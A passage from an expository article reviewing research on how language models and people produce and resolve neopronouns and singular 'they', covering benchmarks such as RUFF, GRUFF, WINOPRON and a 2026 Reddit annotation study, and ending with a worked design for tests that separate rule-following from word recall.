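Putting the question in words did not solve the problem. Llama 2's chat versions and Flan-T5, another family of instruction-following models, also lost accuracy as distractors were added. Asking the largest Flan-T5 model to think step by step made it less accurate. It often answered immediately instead of working through the story, and sometimes gave a different final answer. Later models trained in step-by-step reasoning did better than their predecessors, but Gautam found that they still lost accuracy when a distractor appeared.

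### Which wrong pronoun the models choose

In the bartender story, a model can make three kinds of error. It can repeat the distractor's pronoun, *her*; use its default, the pronoun it would choose without any context, for example *him*; or pick something else, such as *them*. If the model's default is also *her*, the first two errors look the same, so Gautam and colleagues left such cases out. Between 74 and 93 per cent of the remaining errors were either repetitions of the distractor's pronoun or returns to the default.

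In decoder-only models, the share of errors that repeated the distractor's pronoun rose with the number of distractors and levelled off just below 85 per cent. In encoder-only models, that share fell as distractors were added, and more of the errors came from reverting to the default pronoun. This shift was strongest in BERT-large, whose most common error with two or more distractors was reverting to the default.

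Larger models generally repeated the distractor's pronoun more often and used their default pronoun less often. Greater size seems to have made models more responsive to the text they were given, including the sentences about the wrong person.

### The same test in German

German nouns and articles carry gender, which should make it easier to keep two people apart. Mewes and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with GRUFF, a German counterpart to RUFF that uses the same 60 pairs of people. GRUFF combines four noun systems with four pronoun sets. The table shows these forms for *the vet* and the models' average accuracy over stories with an introduction and zero to five distractors.

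| Noun system | The vet | Subject, direct object, indirect object and possessive | Average accuracy (per cent) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der Tierarzt | er, ihn, ihm, seine | 66.5 | 10.6 |
| Feminine | die Tierärztin | sie, sie, ihr, ihre | 63.2 | 12.6 |
| De-e | de Tierarzte | en, en, em, ense | 23.5 | 26.1 |
| Gender star | dier Tierarzt\*in | xier, xien, xiem, xiese | 66.7 | 29.5 |

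The researchers translated 111 of the 240 gap sentences from RUFF and wrote the other 129 from scratch, because some of RUFF's sentences would have sounded unnatural in German or tested something else. The parts combine into more than seven million stories, from which they drew three samples of 2,880 for each number of distractors.

Three native speakers of German correctly filled in every gap in 600 stories, again 100 for each number of distractors. One was the study's lead author, and another had worked with neopronouns before. The third, a student, had no experience with gender-fair language or neopronouns, so at least one newcomer could pick up *xier* and *en* from their use in a single sentence.

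All seven models were open. The four encoder-only models were two sizes of GBERT, which is trained on German, and the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The three decoder-only models were the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of SauerkrautLM, a German adaptation of Llama 3. The researchers ran the decoder-only models in compressed form and scored all seven by forced choice among the four pronouns.

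#### With and without an introduction

Mewes and colleagues first gave the models only the gap sentence, such as *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends"). The feminine noun takes *sie*, and the masculine *der Tierarzt* would take *er*. The models were nearly perfect with both nouns.

When the pronoun referred to a De-e or gender-star noun, the researchers counted either neopronoun as correct, but accuracy was still close to zero. There were only four options, so the models must have chosen *er* or *sie* almost every time. No people took this part of the test, and a German speaker who had never come across *xier* couldn't have supplied it either. The result shows that the models had not learned to connect these nouns with these pronouns, but not that people would do better.

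The models were much better at reproducing neopronouns once an introductory sentence had used *xier* or *en* for the vet, and they stayed accurate on *er* and *sie*. Distractors then lowered accuracy for every pronoun set, which is why the averages in the table are so far below 100.

The drop for *er* and *sie* is more surprising than the one in English. The noun in the gap sentence, such as *die Tierärztin*, already determines the pronoun, so a model doesn't need the introduction. Given that sentence alone, the same models almost always chose the right pronoun, but over all the stories they were right only about two times in three on average. The distractors therefore often caused errors that the models would not otherwise have made.

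#### Why *xier* did better than *en*

On average the models handled *xier* about as well as *er* and *sie*, and the small differences are not statistically significant. Results for *xier* varied far more from one setting to another than those for *er* and *sie*, as its large standard deviation shows. The models did significantly worse with *en*, scoring 23.5 per cent, which is about what random guessing would give.

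The nouns could have caused the difference, because *en* always came with De-e nouns and *xier* with the gender star, so the researchers swapped the pairings. *Xier* still got 61.1 per cent with De-e nouns, and *en* got 23.3 per cent with the gender star, so the difficulty lies mostly in the pronoun.

They attribute this to how often *en* appears inside other German words. It ends most verbs in their basic form and starts the common prefix *ent-*, and *em* also begins many words. *Xier* looks like nothing else in the language. English *co* is similar to *en* because it is common in web text but rarely a pronoun. If the explanation is right, the neopronouns that look most like ordinary German may be the hardest for models to learn. The study did not examine how its models' tokenizers split the two words, so the explanation is untested.

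#### Errors and stereotypes

In most errors, the models again repeated the distractor's pronoun. With one distractor, these repetitions made up 57 per cent of errors for the smaller SauerkrautLM model, about three-quarters for the two larger decoder-only models, and 81 to 86 per cent for the encoder-only models. With two distractors, they reached 95 per cent for GBERT-base.

In three of the four encoder-only models, this share was highest with two distractors, whereas in English it was highest with one. Mewes and colleagues take this as a sign that German gender marking protects a model against a single distractor. On its own, this is weak evidence, because a share of the errors can rise even while a model makes fewer mistakes overall.

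The researchers also found that some occupations drew pronouns that did not match the gender of the noun. When the pronoun was a direct object, the models used *ihn* ("him") too often for hairdressers, planners and chefs, and *sie* ("her") too often for counsellors, cashiers and stockbrokers. These tendencies did not hold reliably across grammatical cases or across most of the models. The models were also about as accurate on *sie* as on *er*, whereas the English models had done better on *he* than on *she*. Mewes and colleagues conclude that explicit gender marking reduces bias. That is plausible, since the model can use the noun's gender instead of the stereotype, but the English and German studies used mostly different models, which could account for part of the contrast.

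### How much the comparison with people proves

The human scores come from two people in English and three in German, including an author of each study. They worked with written instructions and the text in front of them. Their near-perfect results show that the stories are clear and that the task is easy for a careful reader. The results are only weak evidence of how often people use the wrong pronoun in conversation, when they have to remember the right one while speaking.

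At least one RUFF item is ambiguous. The sample item that Gautam prints ends, "The bartender made a strong drink for ___ to get a bigger tip." The intended answer is *xem*, on the reading that the bartender made the drink so that xe would get a bigger tip. But the sentence can equally mean that the drink was for the customer, which would make *her* correct. The high human scores suggest that such items are rare, or that the annotators had noticed what kind of answer counted as correct. Ambiguous items cannot explain a fall of 34 points.

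RUFF also has a shortcut, which Gautam and colleagues acknowledge. The introduction always comes first, so a program that copied the first pronoun in the story would score 100 per cent without understanding anything. Other items can be guessed by association, since a janitor is more likely than a child to mop a floor. The researchers therefore advise against training models on RUFF or putting its items in a prompt as examples. The shortcut makes the models' failures more striking, because copying the first pronoun would have been enough, but a high score from a future model would be harder to interpret.

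Both benchmarks use stories built from templates, and most of their scores come from forced choice. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, checked whether forced choice predicts what a model writes. They ran three tests of misgendering, including RUFF and MISGENDERED, as both forced choice and free writing on six open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families. The two versions gave different results on 20.2 per cent of items overall and 24.2 per cent of those with *xe*.

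Some of that disagreement arises because the program graded each free-text continuation by its first pronoun, even if that pronoun referred to somebody else. Two of the researchers therefore checked 2,400 continuations by hand. They found that models often repeated the name or occupation instead of using a pronoun, which a forced-choice test can't measure. They also noticed, without counting the cases, that models tended to give everyone in a story the same pronoun, so that a programmer who uses *xe* might have a boss who uses *xe* too. In RUFF, by contrast, the usual error was to give the main character somebody else's pronoun. Models may therefore make errors in free writing that neither RUFF nor GRUFF measures.

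The age of the models limits the comparison more than anything else. The newest models tested on RUFF date from 2023, and GRUFF left out both models with extensive training as chatbots and models trained to reason. No results on either benchmark appear to be public for the frontier models of 2026. This is partly because Gautam and colleagues avoided commercial models whose makers did not guarantee to keep the test data out of later training, and Subramonian and colleagues left out closed models because nobody outside the companies can check whether they have already trained on the tests. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet did very well in 2025 on gaps in texts with only one person, but those results don't show how they or their successors would do with two. People have therefore been shown to do better on this task only than older or smaller open models.

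## Working out whom a pronoun refers to

In RUFF and its German counterpart GRUFF, the model has to supply a pronoun, whereas in pronoun resolution the reader has to work out whom a pronoun already in the text refers to. People mostly do this without noticing, using a few clues that Jäggi and colleagues describe. A singular pronoun should refer to one person, and *she* should refer to someone the text has presented as a woman. If two candidates remain, readers favour the subject of the previous sentence, so after "Anne had dinner with Sarah", most people take *she* to mean Anne.

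Neopronouns give the reader fewer clues than *he* or *she*. *Xe* refers to one person but doesn't help the reader choose between a man and a woman, and someone who has never seen the word must first realise that it is a pronoun. Singular *they* is familiar, but it may suggest a group.

### How people read new pronouns

Opponents of the Swedish neopronoun *hen* have argued that it is hard to read. Vergoossen, Pärnamets and colleagues tested this in *Are New Gender-Neutral Pronouns Difficult to Process in Reading?* (2020), using an eye-tracker to record where readers looked and for how long. They analysed the reading of 120 people, mostly young students, who each read 48 pairs of sentences such as "The nurse signed the contract. Hen looked forward to starting the new job." The noun in the first sentence was gender-neutral (*person*), gendered by definition (*king*, *sister*) or gendered by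 stereotype (*carpenter*, *nurse*). The second sentence used *hen* or the Swedish word for *he* or *she*.

A reader who has trouble working out whom a pronoun refers to can be expected to look longer at it, slow down over the next few words or go back to the noun. The participants did only the second of these, spending 43 milliseconds longer on the three words after *hen* than on those after *he* or *she*. The researchers put this at 0.86 per cent of the five seconds that an average sentence pair took, but it is about 6 per cent of the roughly 700 milliseconds that people spent on those three words. Participants answered 93 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, and the choice of pronoun had no detectable effect on accuracy.

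It isn't clear what caused the delay. The researchers had expected a longer delay after gendered nouns, since calling a queen *hen* implies that the queen is nonbinary, but the delay was slightly longer after neutral nouns. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain it well either, because people who often came across *hen* slowed down as much as those who rarely did, and the delay did not clearly fade during the experiment.

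All the participants already knew *hen*, and most liked it. The sentences also mentioned only one person, so *hen* could not have referred to anyone else. The experiment shows that people who know a new pronoun can read it with very little extra difficulty, but not how well they work out whom it refers to when a text mentions several people.

Results for less established pronouns are more mixed. Jäggi and colleagues review a Dutch experiment in which people read a newspaper text about a nonbinary person and reported understanding it as well with the new pronouns as with *he* or *she* or with no pronouns. In a French experiment, people rated a text with *iel* (a blend of *il* and *elle*) less comprehensible than one that repeated the person's name, but remembered its content just as well. They also rated a text with *al* less comprehensible, and they remembered less of it. Only 5.8 per cent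 of participants knew *al*, while 71.3 per cent knew *iel*.

### How people learn them

English speakers tend to rate sentences with neopronouns as less acceptable than ordinary ones, but these ratings can rise within a single sitting. Pike-Acosta, Seo and colleagues found in *Learning New Neopronouns Or Task Adaptation?* (2025) that people rated neopronouns higher later in a survey. Participants may have got used to the task, but some described the survey as educational, which suggests to the researchers that part of the rise was real learning.

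People can also learn which pronoun a particular person uses. In the experiments of the dissertation *Learning to comprehend and produce singular they*, a brief introduction was enough for people to learn that someone uses *they/them*. *From Ey to Ze* (Callaway, 2022) found that people who are not transgender or nonbinary, but have nonbinary friends or relatives, can learn to use gender-neutral pronouns as adults. Most of the participants were already adults when these pronouns began to spread, so the pronouns a speaker uses are evidently not fixed in childhood.

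Some people adopt a friend's new pronoun within days, while others still get it wrong years later. Jacobs and Grobol (2025) propose a mathematical model of this difference in *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition*. In their model, a speaker gives each pronoun a probability of being right for each person they talk about. For a new acquaintance, these probabilities come from the speaker's general expectations, which reflect the pronouns they have heard before and the habits of their community. The speaker then adjusts the probabilities with each new use or correction.

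Jacobs and Grobol don't give a worked example, but a standard rule from the same family of models shows the idea. Suppose that a speaker has heard others call Robin *xe* a number of times and has never heard another pronoun for Robin. The probability that the speaker now chooses *xe* is

(a × p + n) / (a + n),

where p is the probability the speaker gave *xe* beforehand, a is how firmly they held that expectation, and n is the number of times they have heard *xe* used for Robin. Take two speakers who both started at 1 per cent and have both heard *xe* five times. If one held the expectation loosely (a = 2), the probability is now 72 per cent. If the other held it firmly (a = 100), it is only 6 per cent.

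The same five sentences can therefore affect people very differently, and someone who learns slowly is not necessarily hostile. Jacobs and Grobol predict that people who insist on two genders will have firm expectations, but so will willing people who have met few other pronouns. They also predict that people with many friends outside the gender binary will adapt faster, which fits Callaway's findings.

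The model is still only a proposal, as its creators have not fitted it to data. They also acknowledge that it gives equal weight to every use a speaker hears, so Robin saying "I use *xe*" counts no more than a stranger's guess. The model does not explain why experience with *hen* made no difference to reading speed, because it describes how people choose pronouns, not how they read them.

### The language models of 2022

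In *How Conservative are Language Models?*, Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022) tested language models on the sentences from the Swedish reading study. They used a Swedish version of BERT, the encoder-only model, and tested the English and Danish versions on translations. For each sentence pair they calculated the perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The table gives the results relative to the same sentences with *he* or *she*.

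| Language | *He* or *she* | Plural pronoun used for one person | Neopronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1.49 (*they*) | 2.37 (*xe*) |
| Danish | 1 | 1.21 (*de*) | 3.35 (*høn*) |
| Swedish | 1 | not tested | 1.80 (*hen*) |

Brandl and colleagues describe this as a sharp contrast with people, who they say in their summary showed no extra difficulty, although the Swedish readers did slow down a little. The two measures are also hard to compare, and the researchers found no link between perplexity and the time people spent looking at the noun or pronoun. High perplexity means that a word is unexpected, and a person may also be surprised by *xe* but still know whom it refers to.

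BERT even seemed to use the rest of the sentence to interpret *hen*. The model processes text in twelve successive layers, each representing every word as a list of numbers. In the first layer, *hen* was about as far from the other pronouns as the Swedish word for "book" was. By the sixth, it was close to *han* ("he") and *hon* ("she").

The researchers tested resolution directly with Winogender, a set of 720 English sentences that each mention a worker, another person and a pronoun. In one, a cashier tells a customer that "his card was declined", and a program has to link *his* to the customer. They replaced the pronouns and ran NeuralCoref, a coreference resolution program. It chose the right person for 43.75 per cent of the sentences with *he*, 42.92 per cent with *she*, 27.92 per cent with *they* and none with *xe*.

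NeuralCoref was poor at the task even with familiar pronouns, so that zero is less dramatic than it looks. Choosing between the two people at random would give the right answer half the time. The program scored lower because it could also leave a pronoun unlinked, as it did in most of the *xe* sentences. It apparently didn't recognise *xe* as a pronoun, which is a more basic failure than choosing the wrong person.

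Pronouns mattered much less in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The better of two models got 95.1 per cent of the English items right with the original pronouns, 94.8 with *they* and 94.1 with *xe*. The largest fall was with Danish *høn*, from 80.2 to 75.5 per cent. The other changes were no larger than those the researchers got by replacing full stops with exclamation marks. The researchers suggest that most of these questions don't depend much on the pronoun.

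### Subject, object and possessive forms

Winogender had serious faults. Of its 120 sentence templates, 89 used subject forms, 27 possessives and only 4 object forms, and some contained verbs such as *was*, which don't work with singular *they*. In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) built a replacement with 120 templates for each of the three forms. With four pronoun sets (*he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*), this makes 1,440 sentences. The templates come in pairs that are identical up to the pronoun, so only the ending shows whom it refers to. The examples below are slightly shortened.

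| Form | Shared beginning | Ending for the counsellor | Ending for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The counselor told the patient that xe... | had a duty to report certain issues. | did not have to pay for the sessions. |
| Object | The counselor and the patient agreed on regular sessions for xem to be able to... | monitor progress. | afford it. |
| Possessive | The counselor informed the patient that xyr... | qualifications were in psychology. | insurance covered the cost. |

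The two researchers who wrote the sentences agreed on who was meant in every one. A third annotator judged that 98.2 per cent had a single, correct reading. This figure is the closest to a human score on the test, but it comes from one careful annotator who already had experience with neopronouns.

The researchers tested two programs built for coreference resolution (LingMess and CAW-coref), two sizes of SpanBERT (an encoder-only model with extra training for the task), and five sizes of FLAN-T5. The table shows some of their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a program's links that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct links that it finds).

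| System | *he* | *she* | *they* | *xe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 79.2 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 8.5 |
| CAW-coref | 79.6 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 38.6 |
| SpanBERT, large | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| FLAN-T5, second-largest | 88.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 |

Like NeuralCoref, LingMess had trouble recognising *xe* as a pronoun. It found only 4.4 per cent of the links between forms of *xe* and the people they referred to, though every link it made was correct. The larger FLAN-T5 models had almost no such difficulty. Their developers had trained them to follow instructions for many tasks, including coreference resolution, and Gautam and colleagues think this may have helped them generalise to new pronouns.

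In RUFF, however, models from the same family were less accurate when the story included a second person. A model can apparently be good at working out whom *xyr* refers to and still be unreliable at choosing that person's pronoun.

Object forms were hardest for every system, whichever pronoun set they came from. The second-largest FLAN-T5 model resolved 94.3 per cent of subject forms, 89.3 per cent of possessives and 81.9 per cent of object forms. For the largest, the figures were 96.3, 90.0 and 78.6. One possible reason is that *him* is about half as common as *he* or *his* in large collections of training text. Another could be the sentences themselves, since the researchers found it especially hard to write plausible endings for object forms, and constructions such as "for xem to be able to" are clumsy English. They recommend more work on the question.

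Even the best systems were uneven. The second-largest FLAN-T5 model resolved both sentences of a pair correctly in only 51.4 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. SpanBERT's mistakes depended on the form of the pronoun. Its smaller version linked *them* to a manager too often and *their* too rarely. Testing only *they* would miss this difference, and a single "gender bias" score for each pronoun set would hide it.

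### Answering questions about people with neopronouns

Most readers resolve pronouns to understand what happened. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *The SlayQA Benchmark of Social Reasoning*, tested whether neopronouns make this harder. They started with Social IQa, a collection of short descriptions of social situations, each with a question and three possible answers. They used a program to pick out the items with pronouns for at least two named people, then replaced every form of *he* and *she* with neopronouns. This produced 1,388 items, such as "Sydney caught xyr son Austin smoking pot when xe told em not to."

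Whichever of the three answers gave the text the lowest perplexity counted as the model's choice. The table compares the altered items with the originals.

| Model | Original pronouns | Neopronouns | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 46.4 | 44.2 | −2.2 |
| RedPajama base, 3 billion | 43.3 | 41.0 | −2.3 |
| RedPajama chat, 3 billion | 44.0 | 41.9 | −2.0 |
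| RedPajama instruct, 3 billion | 41.4 | 40.8 | −0.6 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 42.9 | 42.2 | −0.7 |

All five models did slightly worse with neopronouns. The low scores in the first column matter more, because random guessing would get 33.3 per cent. Models this close to guessing have little accuracy to lose, so a small drop doesn't show that they understand neopronouns nearly as well as *he* and *she*.

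Bunzeck and Zarrieß found many items in Social IQa whose official answer is confusing or close to nonsense. One item they print refers to Kai as *himself* and *him* in the description, but as *they* in two of the three answers. They assume that people can generally use neopronouns correctly, but they report no human scores on the altered items, and people might not do very well on questions like these either.

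### One person or several? The comparison of 2026

The most direct comparison of people with current models concerns *they*. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Carlos Hartmann of the University of Zurich asked people and models to label the pronoun in 174 Reddit comments. The options were plural *they*, generic singular *they* ("any expert worth their salt") and specific singular *they*, which here covers both nonbinary people and people whose gender is unknown. To choose, the annotator must work out whom the word refers to, or at least whether it refers to one person.

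Working out whom a pronoun refers to can be difficult in real comments. One commenter complains about "seeing them post on social media but not reply to their personal email". Readers can tell that *them* refers to a single artist only from an earlier comment in the thread. Hartmann's own labels served as the answer key. A colleague who labelled the comments separately agreed closely with Hartmann (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

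Seven of the 73 human annotators were students in Zurich who had good marks in linguistics and spoke English as a second language. The other 66 were native speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 41 of them had declared a background in English language. All 73 were women aged 20 to 27, chosen because earlier research suggested that young women would be especially familiar with new uses of *they*. Each read a 250-word explanation, practised on ten examples and then labelled 48 comments.

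Models in more than 40 configurations got the same explanation, without the examples, and labelled all the comments. Some could also look up the Reddit thread. The table shows some of the results.

| Annotator | Correct labels (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Best single person | 95.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with web search | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google), with access to the thread | 93.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), thread on request | 93.1 |
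| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic), with web search | 91.7 |
| Majority vote of 48 people | 86.2 |
| Zurich students, average | 80.8 |
| 20 selected people, average | 78.5 |
| Prolific participants without a language background, average | 69.0 |
| Prolific participants with a declared background, average | 68.5 |

The majority vote is the most common label that the students and the self-declared language specialists gave each comment. To imitate a researcher picking good assistants, Hartmann formed the selected group by removing people who did worse than chance on the comments that required the thread and keeping the better half of the rest. The unselected Zurich students still did slightly better than this group. The best model is well ahead of all these averages.

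#### How good was the best person?

One of the Zurich students beat every model. This student's 48 comments also seem to have been harder than average, since the three best models that Hartmann lists for them scored 89.9, 89.1 and 87.0 per cent. Kimi K3 isn't among the three, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it scored below 87 per cent on these comments or was left out of the comparison.

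With 48 comments, one answer changes a score by about two percentage points, so the student's overall lead over Kimi K3 is smaller than a single answer. Luck may also have helped, since the student's result was the best of 73, and someone who is right 90 per cent of the time in the long run would make two mistakes or fewer in 48 comments about once in every eight attempts. Luck may have helped the best of the 40 model configurations too, although each of those labelled more comments.

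#### Where people and models went wrong

Kimi K3 labelled every plural *they* correctly but did significantly worse on specific singular *they*. People did about equally well on both, but at a lower level. In Hartmann's statistical test, even on specific singular *they*, the model was not worse than the selected group by more than two percentage points, the margin set in advance.

People made most of their mistakes on generic *they*, partly because of a flaw in the instructions. Annotators were supposed to count *everyone*, *no one* and *nobody* as plural, but many labelled them generic, perhaps because such words take a singular verb or because a statement about everyone applies to people in general. The models mostly followed the instruction. Hartmann regards the human answers as useful because they exposed an inconsistency that the models' answers would have hidden, and has revised the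 categories. But the flaw affected only three comments, and accepting *generic* as correct for them would raise the selected group's average from 78.5 to just 79.7 per cent.

The models did not reliably identify which comments required more context. When GPT-5 could look up the thread, it did so for 106 comments, but only 28 of them needed it. On comments that depended on their thread, both versions of GPT-5 with access to the thread did worse than the version without it. Long threads contain many people whom *they* might refer to, and the model may have picked the wrong ones.

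#### What the result changes

Typical annotators no longer resolve ordinary English *they* better than models do, though the most skilled might. Most everyday uses of *they* are plural, which favours the models further. When Hartmann adjusted the scores to the mix of uses in real Reddit data, the selected people reached 92.3 per cent and the best model 98.6 per cent.

The human results are limited because the sample was narrow and many of the paid participants were so inattentive that Hartmann discarded 23 of the 41 self-declared specialists when selecting the better annotators. A low score from someone hurrying through an hour of paid labelling is weak evidence of how well that person understands *they* in a message from a friend. Hartmann also left out comments that were truly ambiguous. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*,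 found that language models do well on standard tests of coreference but often fail when the conditions change slightly, in ways one would not expect of a person.

The comparison also leaves out neopronouns. *They* is one of the most common words in English, and readers have to decide which of its familiar uses a writer intends. A reader who recognises *xe* as a pronoun knows at once that it refers to one person. The FLAN-T5 results suggest that large models could already recognise it as a pronoun by 2024, at least in short, tidy sentences. A fair test of 2026 models would use *xe* in real conversations among several people and give the same conversations to readers who have never seen the word.

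## How to test whether a model follows the rule or recalls the word

A model can get a pronoun right without following the rule, by recalling a common word or copying one from the text. A good test has to make those shortcuts lead to wrong answers.

Neopronouns help separate following the rule from recalling the word, because their grammatical role is familiar and only their form is rare. A model that falls back on the most common word writes *him* where the text calls for *xem*.

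Researchers used unfamiliar words to test for rules long before language models existed. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children an imaginary creature and called it a *wug*. She then showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "Now there are two ___." A child who said *wugs* could not have remembered the word, because nobody had used it before.

### Wug tests for language models

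In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave six models and 160 people a wug test, which asked them to form the plurals of 30 invented nouns. The people were native speakers of English, Spanish, Catalan or Greek, with 40 for each language. BERT failed in every language. The other five models, among them GPT-4, DeepSeek and Grok 3, did about as well as people overall and significantly better in English, where people averaged 84.8 per cent and the best model got everything right.

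Some of that lead comes from the scoring. The researchers counted *sungi* as a wrong plural of *sungus*, although the plural of *fungus* is *fungi*, and people lost points for typing errors that the models didn't make. The nouns also weren't very new, because the researchers made them by changing the first consonant of real words. A model could form the plural of *watellite* by analogy with *satellite* alone. BERT probably failed more because of the format than the grammar, since it normally fills a blank with a single token and an invented plural usually takes several.

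Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how three small models choose between *a* and *an*. To avoid any resemblance to familiar words, they did not spell out new words but made 500 artificial tokens directly as lists of numbers, the form in which a model handles every token. They then varied only the part of each list that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound, and the models' preference moved from *a* to *an* accordingly. The models could not have stored a preference for these tokens, which never occurred in their training. This is the cleanest available method for excluding recall, but it requires access to the inside of the model and cannot be used on people.

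People also know when not to extend a pattern. English speakers say *the cat is asleep* but avoid *the asleep cat*, and earlier experiments found that they treat invented adjectives of the same form the same way. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models can interpret new words in familiar constructions, but that even the largest don't restrict their use of new words as people do. A pronoun test should therefore include blanks where the new pronoun would be wrong, because otherwise a model that starts using *xe* for everybody after seeing it would get a perfect score.

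### Choosing the pronouns

Attested neopronouns such as *xe* are the right choice for testing how a model treats the people who use them. They are weaker evidence that a model follows a rule, because a large model may have read thousands of sentences with *xyr*. Invented pronouns avoid this problem, but a low score on them doesn't show that the model serves *xe* users badly. A test can include both and compare the scores. If a model does well on *xe* and badly on an invented set with the same pattern, it is probably recalling the forms of *xe* rather than following a rule.

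Invented pronoun sets need some care because a string that looks new may be part of many ordinary words, which is probably why German *en* gave models so much more trouble than *xier*. Parts of the string may also give the model clues. A new pronoun ending in *-em* resembles *them*, and a tokenizer may well split it there. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, avoided such clues by using artificial tags that their tokenizer treated as single tokens. This works for a model that the researchers train themselves. Anyone testing a commercial chatbot has to use spelled-out words, and should use several sets, search for each string beforehand and make new ones once the test is public.

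The way the text introduces the pronouns also affects accuracy. In the MISGENDERED test, Hossain and colleagues compared a full sentence ("Aamari's pronouns are...") with a list in brackets after the name. Accuracy on neopronouns was 9.5 per cent with the sentence and 5.9 per cent with the brackets. For *he* and *she*, the brackets did better, with 82.2 per cent against 69.5 for the sentence. A test designer who tries only one wording can't tell whether a low score is due to the pronoun or the introduction.

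### Asking for a form that the text has not shown

A model that gives the correct neopronoun may only be copying it. In RUFF, for example, the introduction already contains the exact form the model has to produce. Gautam and colleagues point out that showing a pronoun in one grammatical case and asking for another would test more of the model's grammar.

If a test uses an invented pronoun set, a reader must be able to work out the missing form. *Xyr*, for example, can't be worked out. The reflexive can, because in all eleven pronoun sets of the MISGENDERED test it is the object form plus *-self*, as in *himself*, *herself*, *xemself* and *coself*. The possessive that stands alone is nearly as regular. Six sets add *-s* to the possessive used before a noun (*her*, *hers*; *xyr*, *xyrs*), three leave it unchanged because it already ends in *-s*, and only *e* and *vi* follow neither pattern.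 A tester can therefore show the object form and ask for the reflexive, as Berko showed *wug* and asked for *wugs*.

Models may not be able to take this step. Oba and colleagues added sentences with invented words to the training text of small models. To teach a model that an invented name takes feminine pronouns, they used either the test sentence itself (the name "has devoted herself"), a similar sentence with other words ("is painting herself") or a sentence with a different structure ("judges her work"). The models learned from the test sentences themselves. For some of the seven grammatical patterns in the study, they didn't generalise from similar sentences even after seeing as many as 100, and they rarely generalised from a different structure. These models were trained on only 16 million words, and learning during training differs from using a word in a prompt, so the result may not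 carry over to today's chatbots.

### Distractors, names and occupations

RUFF and its German counterpart, GRUFF, showed how much a distractor can hurt models that copy the most recent pronoun. The correct pronoun always comes first in those tests, so a test designer should also vary the order and make some gaps refer to the second person mentioned.

Names and occupations also affect which pronoun a model produces. Tang and colleagues paired every group of pronouns with equal numbers of male, female and neutral names, so they could see that some models followed the name when it conflicted with *he*. Trinley and colleagues tested occupational stereotypes with items in which a technician, whom models associate with *he*, uses *they*, while the customer uses *she*. The answer *they* shows that the model used the technician's pronoun, *she* that it used the latest pronoun, and *he* that it followed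 the stereotype. If the technician used *he*, the technician's pronoun and the stereotype would give the same answer.

A word in the gap sentence can also reveal the answer, as *mop* does for the janitor in RUFF. Swapping the two people between sentences, or choosing an action that either could do, removes that clue as long as the grammar still shows who is meant.

### Choosing the people

Two or three careful annotators, as in RUFF and GRUFF, are too few to support a claim about how models compare with people in general. The most useful comparison is with people who have never seen the pronoun, because they are in the same position as a model facing an invented word. Also testing people who use neopronouns or hear them every day would show how much practice helps.

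Both groups should get the same text and answer options as the models. The designer should also decide in advance how to handle slips. Pantelidou and colleagues counted typing errors as wrong, which lowers the human score, and removed participants who got fewer than half the items right, which raises it. Both decisions are defensible, but either can move the human average by more than the gap between people and a good model.

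### A worked example

Suppose the invented pronoun set is *dwo/dwom/dwor/dwors/dwomself*. Every story ends with "The baker prided ___ on the quality of the bread." The verb *pride* always takes a reflexive that refers to its subject, here the baker, so the answer is *dwomself*. The stories vary in whether *dwomself* has already appeared and whether somebody else is mentioned, which gives four kinds of story.

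| Story | Introduction | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A: form shown, no distractor | The baker had bought dwomself a new bicycle. | It had rained all week. |
| B: form not shown, no distractor | The baker was tired because the storm had woken dwom. | It had rained all week. |
| C: form shown, distractor | The baker had bought dwomself a new bicycle. | The customer had made herself a sandwich. |
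| D: form not shown, distractor | The baker was tired because the storm had woken dwom. | The customer was happy because the coat suited her. |

The sentence about rain keeps the stories similar in length, so a lower score with a distractor is not just due to the extra text. The distractor uses the same pronoun form as the introduction because otherwise a model could identify the right pronoun by its form.

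If each model always uses one method and writes its answers freely, a model that follows the rule gets everything right. A model that copies the latest pronoun letter for letter writes *dwomself* in A, *dwom* in B, *herself* in C and *her* in D, so it is right only in A. A model that recalls frequent words writes *himself* every time and is always wrong. A model could also take one of two subtler shortcuts, either using the latest person's pronoun set in the right form or copying the first pronoun in the story letter for letter.

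| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copies the latest pronoun | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the latest set in the right form | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the first pronoun | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Recalls the most frequent word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test with only A stories can't distinguish the first four, and a model that copies the first pronoun would get a perfect score on a test like RUFF, which has A and C stories.

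Real models mix methods. If a model uses each method on a fixed share of the items, the four scores are enough to work out the shares:

- rule = D
- latest set in the right form = B − D
- first pronoun copied = C − D
- latest pronoun copied = A − B − C + D
- frequent word = 100 − A

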